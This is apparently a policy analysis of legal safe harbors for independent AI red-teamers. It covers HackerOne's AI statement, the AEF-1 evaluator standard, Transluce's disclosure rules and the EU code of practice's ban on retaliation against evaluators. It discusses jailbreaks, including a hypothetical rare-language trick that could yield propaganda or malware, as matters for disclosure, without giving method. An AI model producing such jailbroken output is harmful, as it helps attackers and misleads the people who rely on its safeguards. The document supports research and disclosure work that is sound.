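HackerOne's version is better for researchers in two ways. A company that adopts it agrees not to "report" researchers, presumably to the police or prosecutors, which the 2024 draft did not cover. The wording also does not name American statutes, so a tester in Britain or India can rely on the same words as one in California.

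HackerOne's text offers weaker protection against legal threats than the 2024 draft, which ruled out both threatening and taking legal action. A company using HackerOne's text promises protection from "adversarial legal action" and says it will not "bring" any, so its lawyers could argue that it may still send letters threatening legal action.

The statement also leaves out the 90-day wait. A tester could report a finding and publish it the same day without breaking any of the statement's rules, although a company can set a waiting period elsewhere in its program. Allowing same-day publication would suit findings like Reid Southen's, but it would be a poor rule for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon.

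### What HackerOne means by good faith

HackerOne adapted its definition from the Justice Department's definition for security research. It covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include hate speech, bias or a jailbreak. The word "potential" also helps because researchers can't know in advance whether they will find anything.

HackerOne also left the word "solely" out of its AI statement. Its older statement for security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, protects people who access a computer solely to test or fix a flaw, and Anthropic's disclosure policy requires a "sole purpose". An academic who tests a chatbot partly to write a paper is more clearly covered by the AI statement.

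The last part of the definition is narrower, because researchers must use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer or more secure. But the people a model harms often don't use it. If an employer's AI system marks down applicants of one race, it harms the applicants, but only the employer uses it. Artists whose work an image generator copies may never have used the generator. A court might well agree that fixing either fault makes the system itself safer, but the definition would be clearer if it included anyone the system affects.

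The Justice Department's definition also covers research meant to improve a whole class of devices or services. HackerOne kept that language in its security statement but refers only to "the AI system" in the new one. A study comparing refusals across five chatbots to improve chatbots in general would fit the older wording better.

Neither the 2024 clauses nor HackerOne's statement specifies who decides whether someone acted in good faith. HackerOne advises customers to try to agree with the researcher and, if they can't, to look to best practices and standards. That would rule out the sole discretion that Anthropic keeps. But HackerOne words this advice for security research, and a company can adopt the AI statement without promising to follow the advice.

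### Reporting while the program is active

The statement protects research on a company's own AI system that is "reported to us while this program is active". Read strictly, this wording gives testers no protection until they file a report, and none at all if they find nothing to report, though a company would rarely want to sue over a failed jailbreak.

In its own guidance, HackerOne warns companies against tying a safe harbor to terms that researchers accept when they submit a report, because that leaves the status of the work they did beforehand uncertain. Requiring researchers to have submitted a report creates much the same uncertainty.

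Companies also close programs, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it ended its disclosure program on HackerOne after 21 months. If a company with the AI statement closed its program halfway through a tester's six-month study, she might have nowhere to send a report that qualified under the statement. A pause could cause the same problem. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), which counted the programs visible to one researcher's account, found that 135 of 590 had paused submissions. The statement doesn't define "active", so it is unclear whether a paused program qualifies.

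A company could fix this by protecting any research that began while the program was open and by accepting reports for some months after it closed.

### The exclusion of competing products

HackerOne gives three examples of conduct that may be inconsistent with good faith. Two come from ordinary security practice: withholding findings until the company pays, and damaging systems or taking sensitive data. The third, which is specific to AI, is reverse engineering, training or otherwise duplicating an AI system "to create a competing product or service".

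Developers have a legitimate reason to want the exclusion, because a rival could send a model millions of questions, train its own model on the answers and call this research. Without the exclusion, a company that waived its terms might have trouble objecting.

This exclusion clearly wouldn't apply to most red teaming. The tester with the rare-language trick, for example, isn't building anything. But some legitimate research involves imitating a model, either to find out how easily someone could copy it or to study its weaknesses on a local copy. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so a researcher who deletes her copy afterwards should be safe. A nonprofit that releases free models would be harder to classify, as would a startup that tests chatbots to sell better safety filters. HackerOne says only that such conduct "may" be inconsistent with good faith and advises people to ask the company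 first, but an uninvited tester who asks loses the advantage of not having to announce herself.

### Whether the waiver keeps an account open

A company that adopts the statement exempts good-faith research from any terms or usage policies that could interfere with it. If the company then suspends a tester for violating its usage policy, she can answer that the policy did not apply to her research. This is a stronger argument than she would have under an ordinary customer contract.

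The statement would probably not keep her account open. An automated filter might close it in the first week, before she had anything to report and so before the exemption clearly covered her. She could still file a report afterwards through HackerOne, which would not require an account with the developer. But the statement does not oblige the company to reconsider the closure. It includes no appeal, deadline or promise of reinstatement, and the company describes the protection as one against legal action.

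The company could also avoid the argument by not mentioning the usage policy. Many developers' terms let them close an account for any reason. Such a term doesn't forbid research, so the exemption may not cover it. A court might find that the company had broken its promise, but suing would cost the tester far more than the account was worth.

The exemption may help the banned researcher more if she opens a new account. Companies' terms often prohibit this, as Midjourney's now do. Because that rule interferes with her research, the company would arguably have waived it and so could not sue her for returning, but it could still close the new account. To protect accounts properly, a company would have to add the commitments on appeals and reinstatement from the 2024 technical safe harbor.

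### Who has adopted it

No frontier developer appears to have announced adopting HackerOne's statement. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. It listed Anthropic among its customers, along with companies such as General Motors and Uber, but customers don't necessarily use the statement. Anthropic's bounty rules still put jailbreaks out of scope.

An administrator adopts the statement by selecting "Yes" in the program's settings, and a badge then appears on the program's page. Only HackerOne's staff can switch the statement off afterward, which gives researchers some assurance that the company won't suddenly withdraw it. The company has to opt in, whereas HackerOne turns on the older security statement by default for new programs.

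pwnkit found even the older statement on only 171 of the 590 programs, or 29%, more than three years after HackerOne introduced it. pwnkit kept its raw data private, so outsiders can't check the count, and one account may not show every program. Still, if fewer than a third of programs had the default statement, the optional one is probably rarer.

A badge is also a poor guide to how much a company lets people test. Adopting the statement doesn't change a program's scope, so a bank could add it to a program that covers only one customer-service chatbot.

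HackerOne offers the statement to its own customers, so some of the companies the campaign most wanted to reach are unlikely to adopt it. OpenAI, for instance, runs its public bounties through Bugcrowd. It could write the same promises into its own policy, but HackerOne could not prompt it to do so with a setting.

### HackerOne's commercial interest

Companies pay HackerOne to run bounties and AI red teaming. Those services are worth more if many researchers feel safe enough to take part, so HackerOne has a financial reason to promote safe harbors. It also tells customers that a safe harbor statement may help them under some privacy laws by distinguishing a researcher's authorized access from a data breach they would have to report.

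HackerOne also helped write the earlier paper. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets describe their part in it and cite HackerOne's work with Anthropic as an example of the bounties the paper recommends. The post on Bugcrowd's site similarly suggests that platforms like Bugcrowd should handle the reports. HackerOne now lists the earlier paper among the recommendations with which its statement is "aligned", but because it helped write both, they are not independent endorsements of the same idea.

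None of this makes the wording worse for researchers. A bounty company loses business if researchers stop trusting it, so it has some reason to protect them. It has less reason to push for account protection for people who never use its platform, or to drop a customer that reserves the sole right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith.

HackerOne's Ilona Cohen also hopes that what companies do will influence the government. According to CyberScoop, she said industry needed to do the same groundwork for AI that had helped persuade the Justice Department to protect security research in 2022. That strategy needs visible adopters, and a major AI developer would be the most persuasive.

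### The AEF-1 standard

Developers often say they can't tell a serious evaluator from someone making trouble. Some evaluators have responded by publishing standards for themselves. The best known is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued on December 4, 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, founded and chairs the forum, which is a network of evaluation groups.

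The standard, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, uses "independent" more loosely than the safe harbor campaign did. It can apply to an organization that a developer has invited in, as long as the developer does not control it. Evaluators fill in a checklist on matters such as who controls them and whether their staff also work for the developer. They must also publish and follow a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. Early adopters included METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

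Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard allows serious conflicts of interest. On its checklist, evaluators must state whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they have recent jobs or pending offers to report. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the evaluators correctly answered "No" to the employment question, though they disclosed the talks elsewhere in their report. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from softening their findings in the hope that the developer will invite them back.

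Testers who work without a company's invitation don't risk losing one, but they may worry about their accounts or future jobs. AEF-1 does little for them directly, because it sets duties for evaluators and cannot bind a company that has not agreed to it. If a dispute arose, having followed a published standard might help them show good faith. But a lone researcher or an artist may not have time for a 19-page document written with organizations in mind.

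In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* called on companies to protect evaluators who work inside them from retaliation over unflattering findings, including "retaliatory litigation". Its signatories included Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the 2024 safe harbor paper. A contract gives these evaluators permission to test, but it may also contain a nondisclosure agreement that the company could use against them. The signatories wanted companies to limit such agreements and provide funding that would continue after unfavorable findings. They treated broader access for independent researchers as a separate need that embedded evaluators could not meet.

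### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026, partly to meet AEF-1's requirement. Under the policy, Transluce handles security vulnerabilities differently from behavioral flaws.

Transluce counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible and clearly undesirable, gives malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and has a specific, feasible fix. Most are conventional security holes, but Transluce also includes a few of the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer because the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem.

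Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing behavioral flaws, which include hate speech, manipulation, extremism and bad responses to people in mental distress. It considers whether a practical fix exists, whether the company is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot handles suicidal users badly, for example, publishing early may help people choose a safer product without giving criminals anything useful.

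The rare-language trick could be either a behavioral flaw or a universal jailbreak. If it produces only propaganda, it looks like a behavioral flaw, and Transluce might publish at once. If it also gets the model to write working malware, it looks more like a universal jailbreak, and the developer would normally get up to 60 days before publication. A researcher may not know which she has found until she tests more topics, and each additional test may also breach the usage policy.

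This approach fits AI better than one waiting period for everything, but it conflicts with the 2024 draft. Someone who followed Transluce's rules and published after 60 days would lose the protection offered by a company that required 90, as would someone who published a behavioral flaw without notice. HackerOne's statement has no waiting period but requires a report to the company, so it would not protect someone who published without ever sending one.

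Transluce also gives developers a reason to offer protection by saying it may withhold advance notice from any company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or evaluators. Such a company might learn about a serious flaw only when its customers and critics do. One nonprofit can't put much pressure on a large developer this way, and withholding notice of a dangerous jailbreak could hurt the public as well as the company. The threat is even weaker for behavioral flaws, because Transluce may not warn developers about those in advance even if they have a perfect safe harbor.

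## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice comes closer to what the campaign requested than any other official text published since the letter. In it, developers of the most capable models promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against certain outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. But each developer selects those evaluators, so the promise probably does not cover a researcher who tests a chatbot uninvited.

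### What the code is and who signed it

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk is roughly risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the European market and can spread widely. The code, dated July 10, 2025, gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which contains the rules on outside evaluators.

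By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is optional for companies whose models pose no systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so the list doesn't show which of the smaller signatories have duties under the chapter.

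Meta refused to sign and said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) noted that Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Midjourney and Inflection, both in the organizers' 2024 survey, are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. These companies must still obey the AI Act where it applies to them, but they have made no commitments to evaluators under the code.

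The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. For signatories, the Commission said its enforcement would focus on whether they follow the code (European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*). A signatory that breaks its promise to evaluators therefore risks regulatory action, while a company that ignores its own disclosure policy usually does not.

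### Outside testing before and after release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has separate rules for testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards.

Appendix 3.5 deals mainly with testing before release. A developer must bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as run its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are assessing, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. Under Appendix 3.4, the developer must give them suitable access, computing power and time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer commissions these evaluations, and neither appendix contains a promise about retaliation.

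A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

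Under Measure 3.5, once a model is on the market, the developer must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, to that version's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards lets evaluators compare what the model can do with what its safeguards stop. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies to this measure.

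Developers must publish the criteria they use to judge applications. They may analyze evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train models on the test prompts or the answers without permission. The limit on training helps evaluators who want to reuse a test, because a model trained on the questions could pass without becoming safer.

Measure 3.5 amounts to a researcher access program with a safe harbor for the people admitted to it. Samwald and colleagues call these people "independent" because they do not depend on the developer for money or management and the developer does not control their conclusions. This is a looser sense of the word than the campaign's.

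### The ban on retaliation and its conditions

Signatories undertake that they "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators over their testing or publications. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer expressly permits it.
- They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
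- They do not intentionally put public safety and security at significant risk through the way they use their access.
- They do not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others in the supply chain. Publishing under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat.
- They follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The developer must state in that procedure that it cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It can do so for longer only when this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

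None of the conditions mentions good faith, and none requires evaluators to have a single purpose, as Anthropic's disclosure policy does. The condition about public safety may be hard to apply, because an evaluator testing whether a model helps with biological weapons has to ask for that help, and a cautious developer might call the request itself a risk. The word "intentionally" gives the evaluator some protection, but she would be wise to agree with the developer in advance on what she may ask for and how she will store the answers.

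### How the code differs from the 2024 commitments

The table sets the code beside the organizers' draft commitments on lawsuits and account suspensions.

| Subject | 2024 drafts | Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone whose good-faith research follows the rules | Evaluators the company has accepted |
| Who reviews applications for access | Independent reviewers | The company, using criteria it publishes |
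| Topics | Any behavior of the AI system | Systemic risks |
| Legal action by the company | No lawsuits or threats of them | No legal retaliation |
| DMCA and CFAA | No DMCA claim; research counts as authorized | No specific wording |
| Terms of service | Company waives them for the research | No express waiver |
| Lawsuits by others | Company makes the researcher's good faith known | No such duty |
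| Accounts | All reasonable efforts not to penalize them | No technical retaliation |
| Appeals and reinstatement | Both | Neither |
| Other people's data | Stop, report it and delete all copies | Keep only what is necessary, then delete it |
| Publication | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | Delay of at most 30 business days, with exceptions |

The code is better on several points for evaluators whom the company has accepted. The wait is thirty business days, or about six weeks, which is less than half the usual wait under the 2024 draft. The rule on data lets evaluators keep the evidence they need for research into what models reveal. They also get free access to a model version with fewer safeguards, which neither of the organizers' safe harbors included.

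The missing waiver matters less because suing an accepted evaluator for breaking the company's usage policy during her tests would look like legal retaliation, even if the terms of service allowed the suit. The code gives her no help if someone other than the company sues her.

It is harder to judge whether the code protects evaluators' accounts, because its glossary doesn't define "technical retaliation". The term surely covers closing an account because its owner published an embarrassing paper. But an automated filter might close an evaluator's account after 200 requests for propaganda, before any employee knows who she is. Although her testing caused the closure, the company could argue that an automatic ban isn't retaliation. The organizers' commitments on appeals and reinstatement would have restored her access whether or not the ban counted as retaliation. A sensible company would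 exempt accepted evaluators' accounts from automatic bans.

### An academic who never applied

Suppose the tester with the rare-language trick works at a European university and pays for an ordinary account with a company that signed the chapter. She has never applied for access under Measure 3.5. After she reports her jailbreak, waits 30 business days and publishes, the company closes her account.

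The academic seems to fit the glossary's definition of "independent external", which includes individuals and does not require a university post. However, the ban on retaliation protects "the independent external evaluators", and the paragraphs just before it describe people who get free access after the company assesses their applications. The condition on public safety also refers to "their access". Read together, these passages protect the people the company gave access to, so they do not cover her.

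The better reading is that she is not covered, though she could argue for a wider one. Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and her jailbreak serves that purpose. They also list support for independent researchers among the ways a company can monitor its models. But the list only gives examples, and a general purpose is a weak basis for extending a promise to people its drafters did not mention.

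Her case would be stronger if the company had released the model's weights. Measure 3.5 allows a company to provide access by making a model available for download. The company then doesn't choose who gets access, and everyone who downloads the model arguably has the access in question. This argument would help her only against a lawsuit, since she would have no account to protect.

If she had applied and been accepted, her topic would probably have qualified. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Propaganda aimed at large populations falls under harmful manipulation. A study of how a model describes job applicants of different races is less certain to qualify, because discrimination is only one of the examples that companies draw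 on when looking for further risks. Reid Southen's work on copied film images would almost certainly not qualify.

Even without protection, the academic could complain to the AI Office. Gao reported that its complaint tool is open to any person or organization. But she is not a party to the code, and it gives her no right to get her account back. The AI Office gets its power to fine from the AI Act, so it would presumably have to connect the closure to a failure to assess or reduce risk, and one lost account would rarely be enough to do that.

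### How the provisions developed

The experts wrote three drafts before the final text. The first would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The outlet noted that the AI Act did not provide for such external audits.

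In comments on the drafts, developers argued that outside assessment should be encouraged only in some circumstances, such as when a company lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. They also objected that giving evaluators broad access and engineering support went far beyond current practice, in which companies let in a few chosen assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. When the third draft came out in March 2025, some industry bodies still called the external risk assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The security concern has some force, since a thief or a hostile government would want a model without its safeguards.

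The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, thought the third draft much weaker overall than the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to excuse themselves from external assessment. The final text, a compromise, requires outside testing before release unless a company qualifies for one of the two exemptions. It no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester, so companies have to find their own. After release, signatories must also give evaluators free access and promise not to retaliate against them.

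The campaign probably influenced that promise. The words "legal or technical" closely match the organizers' two safe harbors, and two people connected with the campaign helped lead the drafting. Marietje Schaake, who signed the letter, chaired the working group on governance. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the organizers' paper, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, which did not write the Safety and Security chapter. None of this shows who proposed the clause, and the consultation was large. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. It is unclear whether the organizers used the consultation to press for the clause.

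### What signatories have done

No signatory is known to have published criteria for choosing evaluators under Measure 3.5 or to have announced free access for those evaluators. A company can report much of its compliance privately to the AI Office, but it has to publish the criteria so that evaluators know how to apply.

Just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work aligns with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The outside testing it has described in most detail is the kind in Appendix 3.5. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company gave testers secure access to early versions of GPT-5 and coordinated assessments of risks such as deception and cyberattacks. Anthropic gives approved researchers free API credits, which might count toward free access under Measure 3.5. But the program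 predates the code, and it excludes experimental models, so it may not include a version with fewer safeguards.

The limit on delaying publication is easier for outsiders to check. In its 2025 policy on numbering software flaws, OpenAI asks researchers to coordinate publication with the company, as Anthropic does in its responsible disclosure policy. Neither policy sets a maximum wait. Unless the companies have a separate public procedure for evaluators, they do not appear to meet this part of the code.

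Companies have had some reasons to be slow. The Commission accepted in its FAQ that signatories might need time to put the measures into practice, and it could not enforce them for the first year. But companies did have help from the evaluation group METR, which released a free template in August 2025. The template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), includes a part on independent external assessors after a model's release.

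### What the AI Office has done

On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has not announced any action over access for evaluators or retaliation against them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

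The office has paid more attention to who is fit to evaluate a model. At an online workshop on July 15, 2026, it presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). The invitation to the workshop concerned standards for evaluators "when engaged by" developers (European Commission's *Call for participants*, 2026). Scores could stop a company from hiring a friendly but unqualified firm. They could also make it harder for a lone researcher with no track record to get access under Measure 3.5, if companies use them as criteria.

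A further workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office asks on what grounds a company might redact or delay an evaluator's report, and for how long. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a GovAI white paper that the office cites as an example, recommends that any such evaluator's agreement with the company include legal protections and a safe harbor.

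### Researchers' objections

Researchers mostly object to companies' control over outside testing in general, which the code reduces but does not end. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that testing on their terms narrows the purpose of evaluation to what developers need. *Frontier AI Auditing* shares Bak-Coleman's concern that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access. The ban on retaliation only partly addresses this, because a company that declines to renew an evaluator's access can say that it had better applicants, and the code does not provide for outside review of the choice.

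Companies may also favor people who are already well placed when they select evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a field concentrated in well-resourced settings, with evaluators from the Global South consistently underrepresented. A researcher well suited to find a jailbreak in a rare language may lack the publications or contacts that companies look for in applicants.

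The AI Office could close the main gap without amending the code, because signatories agreed to interpret the code in line with the office's guidance on the AI Act. The office could advise that the ban on retaliation protects anyone who is independent of the company and meets the five conditions, whether or not they applied for access. Companies would probably object that they had agreed to narrower protection.
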